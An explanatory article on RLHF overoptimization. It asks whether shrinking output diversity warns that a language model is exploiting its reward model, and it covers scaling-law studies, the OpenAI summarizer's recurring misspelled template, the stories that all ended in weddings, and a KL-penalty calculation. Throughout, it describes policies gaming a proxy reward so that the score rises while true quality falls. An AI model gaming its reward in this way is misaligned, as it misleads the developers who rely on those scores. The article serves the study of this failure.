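# Loss of output diversity as a sign that a language model is exploiting its reward model

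## Reward models, overoptimization and the measurement of diversity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. OpenAI used this kind of training for ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for Claude.

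Policies trained this way often become less varied, so that sixteen answers to one question resemble each other more than they did before training. Such policies also sometimes exploit mistakes in the reward model, which raises the score without improving the answers, and the outputs that do this can be strikingly alike. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the signs of over-optimization in early chat models, along with an output that repeats the word "Javascript" endlessly. Treating loss of variety as a symptom of exploitation is appealing, partly because variety is easier to measure than true quality. Testing that idea requires understanding how the score is produced, how it can diverge from quality, and what diversity metrics measure.

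### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A labeler sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. One model, asked who the South African president is, answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeler preferred the second answer.

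The usual statistical model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives every answer a hidden reward r and makes the choice depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88% chance. To build the reward model, developers typically replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They then train the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The loss for a comparison is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

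Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also don't include the labeler's reasons. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious than the other answer, so a reward model can fit the labeler's choice by rewarding correctness, length or caution. More comparisons reduce this ambiguity but rarely remove it.

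### Training a policy against the score

The policy begins as a copy of a model that has already learned from written demonstrations, and that starting point serves as the reference model. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward, since it stands in for what people want. With nothing to hold it back, as Liu and colleagues put the worry, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance:

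objective = average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The policy that maximizes this objective weights each of the reference model's outputs by an exponential of its reward, and β sets how steeply the weight rises with reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used β = 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. With that β, an answer 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 20, or 0.15 points of reward, which is small given that a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons.

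KL divergence from the reference model measures how much a policy's output distribution has changed, which doesn't show whether its outputs have become less diverse. Suppose the reference model gives each of four answers about a quarter of the time. A policy that gives one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each has a KL divergence of about 1.22 nats and has lost most of its diversity. A policy that instead gives four other answers about equally often, all of which the reference model almost never produced, has a higher KL divergence but is as diverse as the reference model.

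Best-of-n sampling applies a reward model without reinforcement learning. The developer draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The method is convenient for experiments because its KL divergence from the starting model depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

A reward model trained on limited comparisons will score some outputs wrongly, and harder optimization makes the policy more likely to find those errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required too many human labels, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million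 to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both scores, with the gold score used only for evaluation.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it for a while, flattened and then fell. Training past that peak is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, two simple curves described the gold reward:

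best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and declines more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it still held at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the original data alone. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the decline started later and was gentler.

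A riddle in the paper's appendix shows how the proxy and gold rewards diverge. It asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At 30,000 samples the top answer was a pothole, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only when results are averaged over many questions.

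The gap between proxy and gold reward can widen even while quality improves. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so both the gap and quality grow without limit. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to the policy moving to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where patterns it learned, such as longer answers being better, no longer hold. The sign of exploitation is therefore a gap that widens because the proxy rises while gold stalls or falls, which is what "widens" means from here on.

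In these runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and Lambert still calls the penalty the main control in practice. KL distance is also a poor scale for comparing optimization methods, since reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n for a similar curve.

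The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in three methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure of quality. When the KL budget was wide, quality peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

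Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the synthetic setup in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward reachable by optimizing a proxy grew only like the square root of log M. In their theory, the sensible KL budget is about log M, so doubling the comparisons allows roughly 0.7 more nats of safe optimization. They tested best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

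Outside such setups, developers have no gold model to compare against, and testing on new examples with the same metric does not reveal over-optimization. Lambert explains why in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook. An overfitted model does worse on new examples by the same metric, but an over-optimized policy really does score better on the proxy, even on new prompts, because the fault lies in the metric. Developers therefore need a different measure. In an experiment that the chapter describes, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimized against one of them. The other model's scores stopped tracking the first's at about 150,000 training samples. Other work uses GPT-4 verdicts and human ratings for the same purpose. All of these measures are proxies of some sort, as was the 6-billion-parameter gold model,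 whose scores could not reveal any mismatch between its labels and what people actually want.

The OpenAI curves relate proxy and gold reward to KL divergence. They don't show whether outputs became less diverse, because a policy can reach the same KL divergence with or without becoming repetitive.

### Four ways to measure how much outputs differ

Policy entropy is the measure closest to the training process. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the policy assigns a probability p to every candidate, and the entropy at that step is −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two equally likely tokens are the only possibilities. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the average of this quantity over the tokens of each response, then over responses and prompts.

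Suppose a policy answers "How was the film?" with "It was dull", "It was funny", "It was frightening" or "It was confusing", each a quarter of the time. If each word is one token, the first two tokens are certain and add no entropy, while the last adds ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The average over the three tokens is 0.46 nats. If the policy instead said "It was dull" 97% of the time and each of the other replies 1% of the time, the average would drop to 0.06 nats.

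Distinct-n is computed from the text alone. It is the number of different n-word sequences in the set divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The four film replies contain 12 words, of which 6 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.50. They contain 8 two-word sequences, of which 5 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.63. The measure comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to make chatbots give fewer generic replies such as "I don't know".

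Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, point out that any similarity score for a pair of sentences can be turned into a diversity score for a set by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign. Most later work reports 1 minus the average. Some similarity scores count shared words. Any two of the film replies share two words out of three, so the cosine similarity between their word counts is 0.67 and the diversity is 0.33. To compare meaning instead, researchers use a network such as Sentence-BERT to turn each output into a vector, then compare the vectors. A cruder rule that can be applied by hand sets similarity to 1 if two replies make the same claim and 0 if they do not. No two of the film replies make the same claim, so diversity by this rule is 1.

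Suppose the policy instead answers "It was dull", "Nothing much happened", "I got bored" or "A tedious evening", again with equal probability. These are four wordings of one idea.

| Measure | One template, four claims | Four wordings, one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy (nats) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 − average word overlap | 0.33 | 1.00 |
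| 1 − average "same claim" | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The word-based measures rank the two sets in one order, and the claim-based measure ranks them in the opposite order. Policy entropy does not distinguish them, because the uncertainty falls on the last word in the first set and the first word in the second, and the average is the same. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, makes a related point: token entropy captures local uncertainty, while diversity is a property of whole sequences, whose entropy is intractable to compute for models of this kind. Sequence entropy is easy to compute for these eight replies, but it does not distinguish the sets either. Both policies choose among four strings with equal probability, so both have a sequence entropy of 1.39 nats. Both kinds of entropy are computed over strings, so they treat two strings as different even when they mean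 the same thing.

This also happens outside toy examples. Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write five replies with different content to a prompt, then pick one and rephrase it five times. They tested how accurately the best threshold on each measure could separate the two kinds of set, where guessing would score 0.50. When the task was to complete a three-word prompt, distinct-n scored 0.68, Sentence-BERT 0.81 and human raters 0.89. The measures can also move in opposite directions during ordinary model training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the base version of the open model Olmo 3 with its fully trained reasoning version on story writing. A length-corrected form of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A classifier that detects contradictions between outputs still rated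 the trained model's stories as logically distinct, so measures meant to track content can disagree too.

High diversity does not mean that a model's outputs are good. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that a random set of sentences can look diverse in both wording and content, and advises against judging diversity without quality. A model that stops producing nonsense will score as less diverse on most of these measures.

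### Within a prompt and across prompts

Every text-based measure above is computed on a set of outputs, and the choice of set matters as much as the choice of measure. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they applied the measure to each prompt's 16 outputs and averaged the results. To measure diversity across prompts, they kept one output per prompt and applied the measure to those 500 outputs together.

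The film replies can illustrate both. Suppose the four replies came from four prompts, about a film, a meal, a concert and a trip, and the policy always gave the same reply to a given prompt. Across prompts, the scores would be those in the table. Within each prompt, diversity would be zero by either similarity measure, and so would policy entropy. In the reverse case, a policy uses the same four replies for every prompt. The replies to each prompt then vary as much as those in the table, but 500 pooled replies contain only 6 different words out of 1,500, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.004.

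That figure is tiny partly because the pool is large, and any text repeats more words as it grows. Kirk and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from as many random draws from the vocabulary. With U different n-grams among T in total and a vocabulary of size V, the corrected score is U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)).

An attractor is a phrase, template or theme that recurs in outputs to many different prompts. It reduces diversity across prompts, so a measure taken one prompt at a time can miss it completely. Measures that pool outputs from all the prompts are not very sensitive to it either. If 500 answers of 200 words each all begin with "Certainly!", that word makes up half a percent of the text and hardly changes an average over the whole text. Counting the phrase directly works far better, but it requires knowing which phrase to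 count.

### What would make diversity loss a warning

For a given training run there are two things to find out: whether diversity fell, and whether the proxy–gold gap widened.

| | Proxy rises while gold stalls or falls | Gold rises with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Diversity falls** | Hit: the policy settles on a few outputs that the reward model overrates | False alarm: the policy drops bad outputs, or concentrates on good ones |
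| **Diversity holds** | Miss: the policy exploits a flaw that many different outputs can share | No alarm, and no need for one |

A run's place in the table can depend on the diversity measure. If a policy exploits the reward model by repeating one idea that the model overrates, but words it many different ways, the run counts as a hit under embedding similarity and a miss under distinct-n.

The value of falling diversity as a warning sign depends on how much more often it occurs in exploited runs than in healthy ones, so examples of exploited runs that lost diversity are not enough to show that it works. Suppose, using invented rates, that one run in ten ends in exploitation. If diversity falls in 95% of exploited runs and 90% of healthy ones, observing a fall raises the probability of exploitation from 10% to 10.5%, which is too small a change to be useful. If diversity falls in 80% of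 exploited runs and only 5% of healthy ones, the same observation raises the probability to 64%, even though more exploited runs would be missed. Cases in which diversity fell but quality did not are therefore as informative as cases in which both fell.

The other requirement is that the alarm comes before gold reward peaks. A later alarm may still help a developer choose an earlier checkpoint, but it cannot prevent the damage. The useful quantity is the lead, the number of training steps between the alarm and the start of the fall in gold reward. KL divergence grows more or less steadily during reinforcement learning, and gold reward tends to fall if training goes on long enough. Any quantity that declines from the first step, as diversity often does, will therefore precede the fall in every run that has one, so a lead alone is weak evidence. A loss of diversity counts as a warning only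 if it happens sooner or faster in runs that go wrong than in comparable runs that do not, and if it adds information beyond the step count and KL divergence.

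## The summarizer with one template and the stories that ended in weddings

Two early OpenAI policies exploited their reward in ways that were obvious from their outputs. One summarized Reddit posts and came to use a single misspelled template for its summaries. The other continued stories and steered all of them to a wedding party. Neither case has a diversity measurement, and only the summarizer has a published gold measure to compare with its outputs.

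### A summarizer at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described the summarizer in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a reference model on the short "TL;DR" summaries that Reddit users write for their own posts, then trained the policy from that model by RLHF with a KL penalty. The penalty was partly meant to stop the policy from collapsing to a single mode, meaning one narrow kind of output.

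To find out how hard they could optimize before the reward model stopped being useful, Stiennon and colleagues trained separate policies with different penalty strengths and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Human preference rose under light optimization and then fell. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. In one respect this is better evidence than the curves from Gao and colleagues, because the gold reward here came from human labelers rather than another model.

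The ordinary policies in the paper had KL divergences of 1.8 to 19 nats from the reference model, while the most heavily optimized one reached 250. For a 50-token summary, that is 5 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token about 150 times as likely as the reference model did. The reference model would almost never write such text, and the labelers' comparisons probably contained little like it.

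OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, shows summaries of one Reddit post at several optimization strengths. The post is by an athletic 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. One summary states his question plainly, apart from the spelling "gymnaste". Another adds "given I live in San Jose CA" to the question, as if a passing remark were a reason it might be too late. The last summary opens with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". Between those phrases is a claim that the delay is hurting his fitness and his academic progress. The summary is still about gymnastics, but the man mentioned no logistics problem and no studies.

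The paper's appendix has more samples from the 250-nat policy, and the same pieces recur in summaries of unrelated posts: "postponees", "negatively effecting", "thoghtwise" and a closing plea for change. Misspellings are a useful clue when they recur, because the posts can't explain the repetition, but a single typo such as "gymnaste" is not.

This attractor is a template with a slot for the topic. An embedding-based measure might well miss it, since a summary about gymnastics and one about an office dispute differ in meaning. Counting the phrases shared by summaries of different posts would reveal it immediately. We don't know how much several summaries of the same post would have differed.

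We also can't tell from the samples whether the template appeared before human preference began to fall. Each point on the curve is a different policy with its own penalty, so we can't search a single run for when the template first appeared. The published samples with the template come from the most heavily optimized end of the curve, well past the peak, and the less optimized summaries of the gymnastics post don't have it. The template therefore confirms a failure that the labelers' ratings had already established, and nothing suggests it would have revealed that failure earlier.

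The successful policies also converged, in their case on the longest length they could use. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and OpenAI still found a 65% preference after controlling for length. A developer who treated uniform length as an alarm would have stopped a policy that wrote better summaries than the human references.

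### The wedding parties

The wedding policy is known from a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, recounted a story heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. In this account, people at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the opening, the policy's continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the policy cut the story off with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano said they had tested only prompts from a fiction dataset.

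Janus introduces the anecdote with the words "something like this", and gives no sample stories, reward curve, KL divergence or human ratings. The nearest published experiment is in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a policy to continue excerpts from books. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a review classifier. They noted that optimizing this reward without a constraint would produce incoherent continuations, and used a KL constraint to prevent that. The wedding stories were mostly coherent, so if the two set-ups were similar, the wedding policy had not been optimized to the point of incoherence. There is no evidence that the wedding policy came from this experiment.

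The stories may have ended in weddings because a weak sentiment classifier is more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then earn the highest score after almost any opening, because the reward depends on how cheerful the continuation is and hardly at all on what came before.

It is less obvious that quality fell. Weddings are cheerful, and a person asked only whether the text was positive might have agreed with the classifier every time. The stories fail by a standard the reward left out, that a story should follow from its opening. In one part of the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the classifier stood in for the human judge, so no proxy–gold gap could have opened there. Most readers will accept that a policy whose every story ends in a wedding has gone wrong, but the main evidence of overoptimization is then the convergence itself, so the case can't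 also be independent evidence that convergence indicates overoptimization.

### The perturbation test

Janus's own experiments compared two OpenAI models: davinci, which had only learned to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The post uses "mode collapse" to mean drastic biases toward particular completions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, which was that the question has no one answer. It often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. Its replies to "Are AIs real?" followed almost the same template.

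A repeated reply could mean only that one string of words had become very probable. To test for a stronger effect, Janus edited a reply partway through and let the model continue from there. These runs used temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, so any change in the continuation had to come from the edit.

The first edit changed "since there" to "since bugs". The continuation fit the new word, then ended with almost the same sentence about each individual deciding whether bugs are real. Another edit inserted the idea that people who think bugs are real mistake shadows for substance, and the closing sentence matched the original word for word. Some edits broke the pattern, and one reply concluded that bugs probably are real, with token probabilities as high as before. Janus had not found corresponding attractors in davinci, even at low temperatures.

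The test distinguishes a single probable string from an ending that the model reaches from many different beginnings. An edit moves the text off the original string, so a return to the same ending shows that the model also assigns that ending high probability from other starting points. The published test covers only one question and a handful of edits. Measuring how often the trained model and its starting model return to the same ending after edits, over many prompts, would make the test a usable measure of diversity.

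### Why a higher temperature did not help

Some people told Janus that the effect was just a lower effective temperature. Temperature rescales the model's probabilities before sampling, so that at temperature T each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Values above 1 flatten the distribution. If training had only sharpened the old distribution, a higher temperature should have restored it.

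At a temperature of 1.4, the replies about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they followed the template at first, but soon included a nonsensical token that turned the rest into word salad. To see how this can happen, suppose that at some step the template's next token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have one in a billion each.

| Temperature | Template token | Ten sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
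|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1.4 | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.9 | 46% | 12% | 42% |

Sensible alternatives remain unlikely as the temperature rises, because nonsense outnumbers them and gains probability faster. Raising the temperature can therefore increase policy entropy and distinct-n while the range of sensible answers stays narrow.

Janus also asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. On other prompts, text-davinci-002's top choice received anywhere from about 10% to about 70%. Its ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so temperature alone can't turn one distribution into the other. OpenAI probably didn't train text-davinci-002 from davinci itself, but Janus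 found that the likelier starting point, code-davinci-002, resembled davinci in this respect.

Random numbers are an unusual case because the narrowing is itself the error. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect it, since 97 is a good random number on its own. Narrowness is more defensible with "Are bugs real?", because a model that should give its best answer has little reason to vary it. The fault there is in the answer the model settled on.

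### Global and prompt-specific attractors

In text-davinci-002, dissimilar prompts tended to lead to different attractors, such as the evasive template for odd questions and 97 for random numbers. In the model whose stories ended in weddings, every prompt anyone had tried led to a wedding party. Janus called this attractor global and suggested that a policy might first acquire separate attractors, which merge into one as training against the reward model continues.

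If that were right, we might expect to see diversity within each prompt fall first, and diversity across prompts fall later, once the attractors merged. But the suggestion came from comparing two unrelated models, one known only by anecdote, and Janus had not observed any attractors merging.

A simpler explanation is the form of the reward. The same scene can satisfy a sentiment reward after any opening, whereas a reward for answering the user's question requires different text for different questions. The summarizer fits this explanation because its reward model saw each post along with the summary, and the policy kept each post's topic but put the same frame around it. If this explanation is right, whether an attractor is global depends on how much the highest-scoring text varies with the prompt, and a policy could exploit its reward model badly without reaching one global theme.

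### The model that had not been trained with RLHF

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Eleven days after it appeared, Janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which said that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, according to several credible sources. Janus left the observations unchanged and asked readers to replace RLHF with "mystery method".

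OpenAI soon described the method, which it called FeedME. It was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples. Here the examples were demonstrations written by people and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The later text-davinci-003 did go through RLHF, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

The attractors Janus found in text-davinci-002 can't be direct evidence of a policy exploiting a reward model, because, according to the correction, the model's final training stage did not maximize a reward model's score. Exploitation could still have contributed indirectly. When a commenter on the *Update* asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models wrote the highly rated samples, he replied, "A mix of previously trained models." If RLHF had given some of those models attractors, text-davinci-002 could have copied them. Nobody outside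 OpenAI could check, because Leike did not say how the company had trained the earlier models.

Researchers at Conjecture then compared the models directly in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). They found the effect more often in text-davinci-002 than in text-davinci-003, the reverse of what the original title suggests. With Janus's first random-number prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts (two from Janus and two new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line), the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

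The Conjecture researchers also revisited a story that had puzzled Janus. The prompt was a "greentext", a style of short story from the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In text-davinci-002's continuations, the narrator kept leaving just as the story got going. The researchers gave davinci a version of the prompt, and somebody left in six of its first ten completions. Three of the others fell into repetition. This shows that leaving was a likely continuation before any instruction training, so it is poor evidence of what the training did. It doesn't show that davinci was equally narrow at ordinary settings, because the researchers had set the temperature to 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

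They argued that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy's entropy close to the reference model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such restraint. A small enough KL divergence does limit the change in entropy, though they conceded that the constants might make the limit too loose to matter. A policy at 250 nats is too far from the reference model for the limit to be useful. They also described overoptimized policies as having lower entropy, and added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had shown lower-entropy predictions after RLHF. They claimed only that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does.

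The evidence is thin on both sides. We can learn little about a model's essays or stories from a few prompts about random integers. One commenter on the Conjecture post had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry, which reverses the ranking. The same commenter doubted that next-token entropy was the right measure, citing the wedding policy as an example. Such a policy could have many options at each word and include all sorts of comic events before the party, so its token entropy might look normal even though every story ended the same way. The commenter suggested comparing the embeddings of whole outputs. One of the post's authors replied that he had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings but gave up because they put similar completions far apart.

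### From an attractor to a diagnosis

An attractor shows that a model has made some output probable enough to override differences between prompts, but it doesn't show why. The cause may be a reward model that overrates the output, as with the summarizer, or fine-tuning on examples that share a habit, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. It may also be a particular set of documents. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a lighthouse keeper called Elias, who keeps turning up in stories written by language models, back to training data.

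An attractor gives a developer something specific to test. A fall in average entropy doesn't identify which feature of the outputs to examine, but a developer can test the reward model directly on "postponees", a wedding, or the goblins that later turned up in OpenAI models' answers. The developer can take pairs of outputs that differ mainly in that feature, score them with the reward model, and ask people which they prefer. If the feature raises the proxy reward and people dislike it, the reward model has a flaw that the policy can exploit. If people like it too, as they did longer summaries, the convergence may be harmless. For the summarizer, the labelers' ratings provide the human preferences, though only at the level of whole policies. For the wedding policy, nobody has published either the reward model's scores or people's preferences for such a comparison.

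The absence of an attractor is weaker evidence than its presence. Readers noticed the template and the weddings because both were absurd and appeared almost everywhere. A policy can exploit a preference for confident wording in thousands of different sentences, and a person reading one answer at a time would notice no repetition.

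## A calculation: a correct reward also narrows outputs

The summarizer and the wedding policy both converged on stock outputs while training against rewards with obvious gaps. To judge how much of that convergence the gaps caused, we need to know how much would have happened with a correct reward. We can calculate this for a policy that maximizes its training objective exactly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

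For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its proxy reward. Written out, the training objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a distribution:

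π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective can be written in terms of π* as J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and the gold reward does not appear in the formula.

### Three answers and two worlds

Suppose the reference model gives answer A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and the proxy scores them 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Each answer is one token long, so policy entropy equals entropy over whole answers. At β = 0.1, B's score is 0.1 higher than A's, which multiplies B's weight relative to A by e, or 2.72. C's score is 0.1 lower than A's, which divides C's weight by the same factor. The weights become 0.50, 0.82 and 0.07, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 36%, 59% and 5%. At β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or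 148, and B has almost all the probability.

Now suppose the proxy is correct for A and C, but B's gold reward could be either 1.1, which matches the proxy, or 0.5.

| Policy | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Expected gold if B is worth 1.1 | Expected gold if B is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.1 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
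| β = 0.02 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.51 |

If the proxy is right, training to β = 0.02 raises expected gold reward from 1.01 to 1.10. If the proxy overrates B, the same training lowers it from 0.83 to 0.51. Training produces the same policy in both cases, so entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.06 nats either way. The expected proxy reward, the KL divergence and anything else a developer could compute from the outputs and their proxy scores also match. A better diversity measure therefore would not help distinguish the two cases.

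This shows only that a fall in diversity can be uninformative, not that it usually is. Faults in a reward model may tend to produce unusually high scores. If the proxy had scored B at 1.5, entropy at β = 0.1 would have been 0.07 nats instead of 0.84, so a run with that fault would have narrowed much faster than comparable runs. An alarm could use this difference, provided that really excellent answers seldom score that far above the rest.

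Entropy can also rise when a policy exploits a flaw in the proxy. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the proxy overrates the rare answer, scoring it 0.1 higher than the common one. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the rare answer 23% of the time, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.54 nats. Entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when the answers are equally likely, and falls below its starting value only once the policy gives the overrated answer more than 90% of the time. When a flaw lies in text that the reference model rarely writes, exploiting it at first makes the policy's outputs more varied.

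### Equal rewards and unequal outcomes

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula for π* to argue that loss of diversity is what the objective asks for. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

A fixed difference in reward thus multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference model. Some researchers have blamed the narrowing on the direction of the KL divergence and proposed measuring it from the reference model to the policy instead. That changes the formula, but a weak penalty still produces a narrow distribution. The version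 published at the ICLR conference, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this holds for any optimization algorithm.

Mathematics and coding tasks often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The reward term then drops out of the probability ratio between any two correct answers. If the reference model writes one valid proof nine times as often as another, so does the best policy, however low β is. The objective is more fairly described as preserving the reference model's imbalance, although GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design. In the three-answer example, if A and B were correct and C wrong, a very small β would leave A at 62.5% and B at 37.5%. Entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.66 nats, although only the wrong answer would be lost.

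Real training narrows outputs further than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one ordinary run ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored. The formula predicts that both numbers should remain in their original proportions, so something in training must have removed the other.

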